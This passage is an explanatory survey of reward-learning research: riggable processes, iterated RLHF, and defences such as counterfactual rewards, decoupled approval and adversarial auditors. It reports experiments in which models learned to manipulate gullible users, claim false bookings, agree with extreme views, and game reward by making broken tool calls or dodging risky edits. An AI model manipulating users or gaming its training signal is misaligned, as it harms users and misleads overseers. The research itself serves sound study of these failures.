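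This can't happen to an optimal agent with an unriggable process. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty (Theorem 7). A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages. Charging a point for asking the mother is an example.

The proof constructs a relabelling for any riggable process. It takes two actions, a and a′, that lead to different expected reward functions. After relabelling, the function expected after a gives 1 to a and 2 to a′, and the function expected after a′ gives −1 to a and 0 to a′. Both functions rate a′ one point higher than a, but the agent chooses a because each action is scored by the function it leads to, so a earns 1 and a′ earns 0.

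By the theorem, a riggable process allows such a sacrifice, but whether it happens depends on the particular rewards. Without the extra charge, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother.

### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues turned the child's choice into a 4 × 3 grid. A pile of money, worth 10 under R_B, is one square north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If the agent asks neither parent, its reward function is half of R_B plus half of R_D.

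They compared a standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, which uses the reward function it would have learned by going straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct for both. They trained both agents with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of every action in every situation, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its nominal score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
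|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, even odds | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, even odds | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say banker, the standard agent still spends five turns visiting her and coming back for the money. The trip's only benefit is that the agent can then count R_B in full, because its reward function changes only when it receives an answer. The agent sacrifices reward with certainty, since going straight to the money would have been better under both R_B and R_D.

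When both parents would say doctor, asking either of them would leave the stethoscope, worth 1 point, as the only source of reward. The standard agent therefore doesn't ask. It keeps its half-and-half reward function and takes the money, for a score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the reward function that the mother's answer would give, the money is worthless and the true score is −0.1, the cost of one turn.

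With independent parents, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. He agrees with the mother half the time, and the agent then averages 5.2. When he disagrees, the agent fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average across both cases is 2.45.

The counterfactual agent succeeds partly by definition, because it learns from the mother, and her answer is the one counted as correct. The experiments show how a standard agent can go wrong, but they can't establish that she was the right person to ask.

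### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the remedy with an envelope. If an agent's goal is to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change what is written there. If the goal is to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is to maximise the reward that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it can still write a note, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

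The general method is to choose a default policy, work out which histories it would have produced, and use the reward function learned from those histories. This makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. For the financial assistant, R2 would reflect how people would have rated its replies if they had spent the past year using, say, an ordinary search engine.

Nobody observes that alternative year, so developers have to estimate it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat this remedy as one of a family of methods that reward a system only for effects that don't pass through some "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's preferences. They point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify such effects, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions. Developers could approximate the alternative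 year more crudely by keeping a random 5% of users on the default system and taking R2's labels only from them. With 100,000 users, that leaves 5,000 people to supply the labels, and some of them will have heard about the new assistant from other users.

The remedy can also discard good corrections. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update to its reward if nobody would have made that update under the default policy. This matters because developers often revise a signal after a policy has exposed a fault in it. Suppose raters realise they have been overvaluing length only after the assistant starts sending nine-paragraph replies. They would never have seen such replies under the default policy, so the counterfactual R2 keeps the bonus for length.

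Two other problems remain even with a perfect estimate. The agent may still have an incentive to gather more information about its counterfactual reward, and might do so by undesirable means, such as interrogating the user. It may also change people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the second problem in a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

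Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process at run time, "it will almost certainly be riggable". To make a process unriggable, developers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Settling everything in advance also risks the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues described. So a developer who wants to be able to correct the signal midway should expect to fail the strict test, and is better off looking for the main ways the model can influence the revision.

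### Separating the action from the feedback

A less demanding defence blocks one of those routes. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the policy draw two actions independently at each step. The policy carries out one, and training uses only a supervisor's verdict on the other. An action that interferes with the feedback therefore doesn't selectively raise its own score.

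Suppose the assistant can give honest advice, which deserves a rating of 1, or flattery, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to the supervisor's next rating. In ordinary training, honest advice gets 1 and flattery gets 5, so flattery is reinforced. Now suppose the policy independently picks one action to take and one to ask the supervisor to rate, each at random with even odds. It flatters half the time, which adds an average of 2.5 to the rating of either action. Honest advice then averages 3.5 and flattery 2.5, which preserves the true gap of one point.

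The arithmetic depends on flattery raising all ratings equally. If it raised only the ratings for flattery, honest advice would average 1 and flattery 2.5, and training would again reinforce flattery. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of interference. In REALab, a 3D environment built to study tampering, their decoupled agents performed well without tampering, whereas standard agents tampered. The assumption looks doubtful for an assistant that changes its users' tastes, because such changes usually favour some replies over others.

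### Questions for a language-model pipeline

An auditor can't compare every possible policy, but can ask where the data for R2 come from. This includes asking who writes the replies that people compare, who labels them, and whether the policy can affect the replies, the labels, or which examples developers keep.

In many pipelines, the current policy writes the replies that raters compare. The process would still be unriggable if the raters' opinions were fixed and the reward model updated perfectly on evidence, because the choice of replies would then affect how quickly it learned but not what it learned on average. Real reward models extrapolate from the examples they happen to get, so the choice of replies can also affect what they learn. Suppose R1 gives a 2-point bonus for quoting statistics, while raters who checked would deduct a point for invented ones. R2 can learn the deduction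 if the new comparisons include invented statistics. Otherwise, it may inherit the bonus, much as the gridworld agent kept its generous reward function by not asking.

The policy can influence labellers more easily when they have dealt with it before. A paid rater who sees two anonymous replies is harder to influence, because the policy has no information about who will judge it and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and they may rate the assistant after months of its influence. An AI judge built from the policy's latest version adds a different risk, because every change to the policy also changes the judge.

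The selection of training examples is easy to overlook. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards.

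When Composer was likely to fail, it could get a higher expected reward by making a broken call, because Cursor discarded those examples. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and a discarded example earns 0. Once Cursor counted broken calls as failures, they earned −1 and the honest attempt became the better choice. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

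Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object. That seems plausible for code that fails to run, but the argument is weaker when the user likes the bad reply.

Developers could also run a rough version of the formal test by building R2 twice, once from conversations with the current policy and once from conversations with a reference model, and applying both versions to the same 1,000 pairs of replies. Suppose one version prefers the more confident reply in 61% of pairs and the other in 48%, while retraining on the same data with a new random seed changes the figure by only 2 points. Most of the 13-point gap then comes from which model people talked to. Part of the gap may reflect useful new evidence, so someone would still have to read the replies on which the two versions disagree. Developers should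 also compare results across groups of users, since opposite shifts could cancel out, as they did in the chess example.

### Planning to steer, and being selected for it

The formal theory assumes an agent that knows how its actions affect the learning process and chooses the best policy accordingly, so it steers on purpose. The gridworld agents learned to steer without this foresight. They tried out actions, and Q-learning raised the estimated value of those that led to high scores. The agent that never asked its parents had found by trial and error that not asking led to higher scores.

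Uesato and colleagues define incentives broadly enough to cover both cases. An algorithm *incentivises* a policy if training converges on it, regardless of the agent's internal workings. They also look at the direction of each update, because training can push a policy towards tampering long before it converges.

Selection favours steering only if the reward that steering brings is credited to the behaviour that caused it. Suppose developers score each of the assistant's replies once, immediately. A reply that will make a user fonder of flattery next month gets no extra reward for that effect. It may still become more common because the user enjoys it today, but its influence on R2 is then a side effect. Behaviour from before a revision can be credited with reward given after it if developers reward long-run satisfaction, or if they try several models and keep whichever gets the best ratings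 under R2.

Searching a model's written reasoning for plans to influence its training could catch a model that plans, but selection can produce the same influence without a plan. An audit can detect the influence in either case by comparing versions of R2 built from different policies' data.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what behavior selection alone could produce when users supply the reward. The case of Pedro comes from this experiment. In each round, simulated users rated replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. The researchers then trained the model on those ratings with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses individual examples labeled good or bad instead of paired comparisons. The model explored only by random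 sampling.

The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings, with conversations of one or two turns. Other language models played the users.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
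| Advice on a risky action | Having taken the action and enjoyed it | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. It also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations. The researchers therefore made most users independent-minded and left a minority "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating the rest appropriately. It did this even when the background information didn't say outright that those users were gullible.

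An example with invented ratings shows how a 2% minority can matter. Suppose independent users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the 2% who are gameable rate good advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790, and giving everyone harmful encouragement averages 0.116. Giving independent users good advice and gameable users harmful encouragement averages 0.802. A developer watching the overall score would see a gain of only 0.012 over good advice for everyone, but the gain within conversations with gameable users is 0.6, which is a strong training signal.

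Two defences had mixed results. Adding safety data to the training mix, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, although it improved scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed little change. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's.

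Williams and colleagues then asked models to reason in writing before replying, something the models had not done during training. In this reasoning, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and they often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. The researchers were cautious about this result because it is hard to tell whether the reasoning reflects a plan or a justification the models produced for behaviour they had already learned.

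Most of these results concern exploiting a signal rather than steering its revision. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes to the people who give feedback. The risky-advice setting came closest to steering, because the model's advice changed what users did, which affected their later ratings. But each conversation began with a new simulated user, so the experiment couldn't test whether months of influence would change a population of raters and, through them, the next reward model.

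### Rebuttals and evidence from real users

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication of the experiment. Williams and colleagues had no real users and drew support from a human study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which reported that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

This support has since weakened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code for the study's reading-comprehension task. They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all. Since neither model had the information needed to identify the right answer, the reward model could reward little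 except persuasive writing.

When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They corrected only one of the study's set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. All three authors, including Carroll, who also co-wrote the user-feedback experiment, still accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead users, but they doubt that the 2024 study shows how strong that incentive is with paid annotators.

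The best evidence from real users comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts each. The version with the greatest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, an increase from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages.

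The helpfulness score of the version with the heavier weight on hearts fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who wasn't leaving. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. A version with a third of that weight gained 9.7% more hearts, lost 4% in helpfulness and didn't repeat its goodbyes in this way.

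The Meta test confirms that a model can learn to exploit real users' approval, although an unnecessary goodbye is far milder than encouraging drug use. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be vulnerable, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model treated those users differently. Meta trained both heart-seeking versions against the same reward model, so the test does not show how their cheerier conversations would have changed the next reward model.

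## Retraining a learned reward model in rounds

After Meta's chatbot learned to get hearts by saying goodbye, an obvious fix would have been to have raters judge the new replies, retrain the reward model on those judgments, and train the chatbot again. Developers call this *iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback* (iterated RLHF).

### The loop

Developers start from a *supervised model*, which they have already trained to imitate example answers. Each round then has four steps:

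1. The current policy writes two replies to each of a set of prompts.
2. People, or a model standing in for them, choose the better reply in each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, with or without the choices from earlier rounds.
4. They train the policy against the new reward model, and the resulting policy writes the replies for the next round.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the practice of retraining a reward model in rounds to Yuntao Bai and colleagues. Bai's team used it in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable among high-scoring replies, where it had little data.

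The loop should help because it trains the reward model on the kind of reply it has to score. In round one, R1 learns from the supervised model's replies, which in the financial assistant's case are a paragraph or two long. Among those, longer replies tended to be better. Suppose R1 extrapolates and gives a nine-paragraph reply a score of 4 and a concise one a score of 2, which predicts that people will choose the long reply 88% of the time. The policy then learns to write nine paragraphs. In round two, raters compare such replies with concise ones and choose the concise one 70% of the time. R2 then fits a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the concise reply, which removes the reward for padding without anyone having to work out what was wrong with R1.

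### How an exploit can survive retraining

Raters may share the reward model's mistake. If they don't check statistics, each new round of comparisons will still favour answers with invented ones.

The comparison that would expose an exploit may also never come up. In the example, raters saw concise replies alongside the long ones, but by the end of round one, the policy might write a concise reply only once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 replies, so there is an 82% chance that none of them is concise. R2 would then only learn how nine-paragraph replies compare with each other. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) explains that standard sampling relies on the policy's own randomness, so it may never produce an excellent reply that has a low probability under the policy. Some algorithms therefore encourage the policy to try replies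 whose quality is uncertain.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a worse outcome, which they call *alignment collapse*. The policy finds replies that the reward model overrates, those replies fill the next training set, and refitting to them reinforces the error. Gauthier and colleagues trace this to a term missing from the usual training objective. An ordinary optimiser treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's replies help to determine the next one. An optimiser that took this into account would maximise

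current score + effect on future scores.

The second part, the *parameter-steering* term, measures how much the average score of the policy's replies would change if a particular reply carried slightly more weight in the reward model's training data.

For example, suppose a very crude reward model gives every reply the same score, the average rating in its training data, which is currently 6. Raters would give honest advice a 9 and padded advice a 3, but the current score gives the policy no reason to prefer one to the other. More honest advice would raise the next average, however, so the steering term is 9 − 6 = 3 for honest advice and 3 − 6 = −3 for padding. Adding the current score of 6 to each gives 9 and 3, the same as the raters' ratings.

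Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of the missing term to training and report that this prevented collapse in controlled simulations and in a pipeline using Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In their tests with small neural networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality.

The argument assumes that ratings reflect true quality. If raters gave padded advice a 9 because the padding impressed them, the steering term would favour padding, and the policy would have an explicit incentive to win raters over, as in Armstrong and colleagues' riggable processes. Adding the term therefore looks safest where the policy can't change how people judge.

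### Four rounds against a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested the loop in practice. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and their reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of human raters, labelled pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps, and every 300 steps the researchers scored its answers to 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

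They ran four rounds in each configuration, usually repeated with eight random seeds. The configuration that restarted from the supervised model and used only the latest data and reward model had four seeds. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 points of reward. The penalty therefore did little to prevent over-optimisation.

In round one, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy's KL exceeded about 200 nats. When the researchers restarted the policy from the supervised model each round, the gold score at that KL was positive by round four, however they combined the preference data. With the best settings, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but their full distributions still diverged at high KL. For most methods, gains were small after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some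 over-optimisation after four.

So retraining did not reinforce errors the way Gauthier and colleagues feared, at least with the best settings. How well it worked depended on three choices.

### Which comparisons to use

By the second round, developers have old comparisons as well as new ones. Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on the latest batch alone, on all batches pooled, or on a sample of constant total size drawn from every batch.

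Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and its advantage appeared by round two. The mixed sample did slightly better than the latest batch. Including each instruction exactly once in the sample added little.

By round four, pooling had also given the reward model 4,000 comparisons to learn from, while the other two methods gave it 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so quantity alone could explain much of the difference, although their set-up was different. The mixed sample is a cleaner test of whether variety helps, because it held quantity constant, and its advantage was small. Comparing four pooled rounds with a single round of 4,000 comparisons would test what the rounds themselves contribute.

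With pooling, the computation needed to train the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues therefore looked for a way to carry information forward with less computation.

### Whether to combine reward models

A *reward-model ensemble* scores each reply with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. Suppose R1 gives a padded nine-paragraph reply 8 points, while R2, R3 and R4, which have learned from such replies, give it 3. Its average is 4.25 and its lowest score is 3. If all four models give a concise reply 4 points, the padded reply ranks higher when the ensemble uses the average, but the concise one ranks higher when it uses the lowest score.

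Developers can also average the models' parameters into a single reward model. Running it takes less compute than running a four-model ensemble, which scores every reply four times.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither kind of averaging improved much on using the latest model. Ensembles benefited more than the other methods from the increase to 160 million parameters, whether they used the average or the lowest score. By round four, they came close to the performance of pooled data. These models are still tiny, so the trend is little more than a reason to test ensembles at larger scale.

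Each member of these ensembles was trained on a different policy's replies, whereas Coste and colleagues' five models shared the same comparisons. One member may therefore detect an exploit that another missed. The members might also disagree after the target norm changes, which would at least give developers a warning.

However, using the lowest score can then keep the reward low for behaviour that developers now want, because the oldest reward model still scores it by the old norm. If R1 learned under that norm to give 2 points to a reply that states the risks first, and R4 has learned to give it 8, the policy receives 2.

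### Where the policy restarts

Developers can begin each round with the supervised model or continue training the latest policy. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise called *linear interpolation towards initialisation*, which starts each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final parameters.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. When the researchers combined the data in the same way but restarted from the supervised model, results improved with every round. Retraining the reward model was therefore not enough to repair an over-optimised policy.

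The policy can therefore keep an exploit after the reward model is revised, even if R2 has none of R1's faults. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's replies become too uniform after prolonged training. R2 may well score concise replies higher, but a policy that writes one only once in 10,000 attempts will rarely earn that reward.

Interpolation did better, and its average results improved steadily, but the seeds that had over-optimised badly didn't recover. It benefited from the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues think it might match restarting if given more rounds. Restarting forces the policy to relearn each time whatever it had legitimately learned. A developer who prefers to continue from the latest policy should at least stop each round early and keep the supervised model as a fallback.

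### What a fixed judge leaves out

The gold model scores a given reply the same way in every round, regardless of any conversations, and its scores are treated as correct by definition. The experiment therefore tests how well retraining repairs a faulty signal, but provides little evidence about what happens when the target norm changes. If the norm had changed just before round four, three quarters of the pooled comparisons would have reflected the old norm, and using only the latest batch might have been better. Restarting from the supervised model may still be wise, because it has had less training under the old norm, but the experiment can't confirm this.

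Retraining a reward model in rounds is not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if training a policy against it and then refitting it to that policy's replies gives back the same reward model. Earlier work on prediction proved that repeated retraining converges on a unique stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data it produces. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition. If two replies score 5.0 and 5.1, a change of 0.2 points can reverse which one the policy learns to write.

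Stability also would not show that the reward model was right. Retraining on the 100 users like Bob was stable too, but the reward model kept rewarding conspiracy content.

### A cautious start

Although a fresh start helps, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimism's Paradox* that online training was less safe when it began with a policy that had stayed closer to its original model. They first trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They used values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for DPO's own β, where higher values keep the policy closer to the original.

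They then trained each policy online against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. The task was solving school maths problems, so they could measure true performance by the share of correct answers. They defined hacking damage as the amount by which the relative change in reward exceeded the relative change in accuracy, summed over the run. It was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest.

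Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between caution and damage, but they computed it from only three experimental conditions. Three unrelated numbers fall into ascending order one time in six, so the correlation can't be statistically significant at the 5% level, although they say it is. They report no repeat runs. They also made the penalty in the online phase proportional to β, so the three runs differed in more than their offline training.

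Their explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. They argue that cautious training makes the policy's replies less varied, which leads it into areas where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit. Disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But entropy was almost the same in all three policies, at about 0.81 to 0.82, and a proof in the paper's appendix implies that it should rise with β instead of falling. The damage score is also fragile because it ignores periods when reward had improved less than accuracy in relative terms, which was most of the run.

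The result is a reason to test more than one offline penalty strength before online training, but it is too weak to justify choosing a looser penalty. It doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues, who varied where the policy started rather than how cautiously it had been trained beforehand.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Full rounds are slow and expensive because each one needs new judgements. Several methods are designed to keep the reward model reliable within a single run, with little or no new human feedback.

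In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reuse the original comparisons but change how much each one counts. A reward model of limited capacity can't be accurate about every possible reply, so it fits the kinds that are common in its training data. Even unlimited comparisons between the supervised model's replies may therefore produce the wrong reward model for a policy that now writes differently.

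Their method uses *importance weighting*. It multiplies each comparison's contribution to the reward model's training by

(current probability of reply A × current probability of reply B) / (original probability of A × original probability of B).

The comparison between A and B counts six times as much if the policy has become three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, and a quarter as much if it has become half as likely to write each. After refitting the reward model, the researchers measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the supervised one, because the reward model should now be more accurate there.

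They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as judge. Ordinary training gave a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model a win rate of 62.9% against reference summaries, and two corrections during training raised it to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final evaluations, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, rose from 66.1% to 69.5%.

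Much of the improvement may come from changes to the KL penalty rather than from reweighting. In a test with one seed, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point for the KL penalty without correcting the reward model produced about two thirds of that gain, reaching 67.5%. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

Ackermann and colleagues also used weights that varied much less than those the formula gives. Raw weights vary so widely that a few comparisons could dominate training, so the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns one million into about 1.014. Ratios for whole replies can be more extreme than a million to one, but most comparisons must still have counted almost equally.

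Reweighting assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. The probability that people prefer A to B appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the full formula, and the two terms cancel only if they are equal, which they no longer are after the target norm changes. Reweighting also can't supply missing evidence. For example, if none of the original comparisons contains an invented statistic, no set of weights will teach the reward model to penalise one.

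### Reading the policy's internal states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) look for extra information inside the policy. As a language model processes a reply, it produces *hidden states*, long lists of numbers that represent the text. Huang and colleagues found that in the deeper layers, two replies with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels.

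The R2M method adds a small module that extracts information from the policy's hidden states and combines it with the reward model's representation of the reply. The module's influence grows during training. After every policy update, R2M retrains only this module and the final scoring layer, which limits the extra computation.

R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, a different policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one run and 78.6% in another. Part of the improvement seems to come from the hidden states. Replacing them with random noise reduced the AlpacaEval result to 25.4%, and retraining only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave 31.0%.

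R2M uses no new human judgements, however. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the reply that the model currently scores highest to the one it scores lowest. If the model already ranks a nine-paragraph reply first, the update will tend to strengthen that preference. The gain in accuracy suggests that the model's rankings were right often enough to be useful on this data, but R2M cannot detect changes in what people prefer.

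R2M may give the policy another way to earn undeserved reward, because training could favour hidden states that raise the score without improving the reply. Huang and colleagues cite rising training rewards as a sign of effective learning, but rewards would also rise if the policy were hacking the reward model, so the benchmark results are better evidence.

### Anchoring the reward model to a checker

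When software can check a task's answers, developers can use information that doesn't depend on the reward model. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for maths problems. Its reward model and a separate rule-based program each compare a solution with a reference answer. When the program accepts a solution, it is right 96% of the time, but it recognises only 63% of correct solutions because it can't read unusual formats.

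At each training step, Cooper picks a solution that the program accepts. Another language model then rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the program checks that the answer no longer matches. Cooper trains the reward model to score the original above the altered version, while the reward model scores the policy's solutions.

Llama-3.2-1B averaged 38.5% on five maths benchmarks before this training, 24.8% after training against a frozen reward model, and 42.7% after training with Cooper. A Qwen model followed the same pattern, although the paper's reported average for its frozen run, 38.9%, doesn't match the five underlying scores, which average 29.2%. During the frozen Qwen run, the training reward jumped almost to its maximum of 1 while accuracy collapsed. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5.

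The frozen reward model agreed with the correct verdict 89.4% of the time on a benchmark for checking maths answers, and Cooper's stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. Two reward models with almost the same measured accuracy led to opposite results. Training pushes a policy towards the reward model's remaining errors, and average accuracy on a fixed set of solutions doesn't show how easy those errors are to find.

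The Llama model scored 42.2% with the rule-based program alone as the reward, so Cooper's advantage over this simpler method was only half a percentage point. Updating the reward model mainly helped by preventing the collapse.

Cooper treats the program and the reference answers as fixed. This is reasonable for maths and might work for parts of the financial assistant's job, such as calculating loan interest, but no program can check whether a worried user needed reassurance or a warning. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily extend to tasks without clear criteria for correctness.

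### Training an auditor against a hacker

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a second model to recognise when a policy is exploiting the first.

In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to earn high rewards while avoiding detection. A small classifier called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a reply is genuinely good. Its good training examples are the preferred replies from the original comparisons. Its bad examples are Hacker replies that score higher than the preferred reply and whose activations differ in an unusual way from those of the rejected reply. As the Hacker finds new exploits, the Auditor learns to detect them.

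In the second stage, the researchers train an ordinary policy on an adjusted reward:

reward × (Auditor's probability that the reply is genuine)^γ,

where γ is 2 or 3. In one test with high-scoring replies, the reward model gave genuine replies an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its scores could hardly tell them apart. The Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a reply at the first probability keeps 79% of its reward and a reply at the second keeps 4%.

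The researchers ran separate experiments on sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on coding tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the results were as follows:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness in the sycophancy test | Reply length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
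| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The ensemble reduced hacking but lowered helpfulness by about 12 points. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's replies did better on every measure. This supports the idea behind iterated RLHF that a reward model improves when it is trained on the exploits it has to score. It also suggests that developers can train another policy to look for those exploits instead of waiting for their main policy to discover them.

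The Auditor did best, although the policy trained with it still cheated on code far more often than the supervised model. Beigi and colleagues explain that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every reply throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen in the second stage. They expect it to keep working because the Hacker tried much harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would. That is plausible for training runs of similar length. Since they retrained the reward model only once, the comparison doesn't show that an Auditor would beat several rounds of retraining.

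The range of exploits covered in training also matters. A Hacker trained only to cheat on code became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, so exploits can spread to tasks where they weren't rewarded. Detection spread less reliably. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could recognise excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, but detection across either of these and code was only slightly better than guessing.

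The method requires a frozen reward model whose internal activations developers can read. When R2 replaces R1, those activations change, and developers would probably have to retrain the Auditor. They would also need new examples of good replies if the target norm had changed. An Auditor that learned what "genuine" means from the old comparisons might treat a reply that opens with the risks as an exploit and withhold the reward that R2 was meant to give it.

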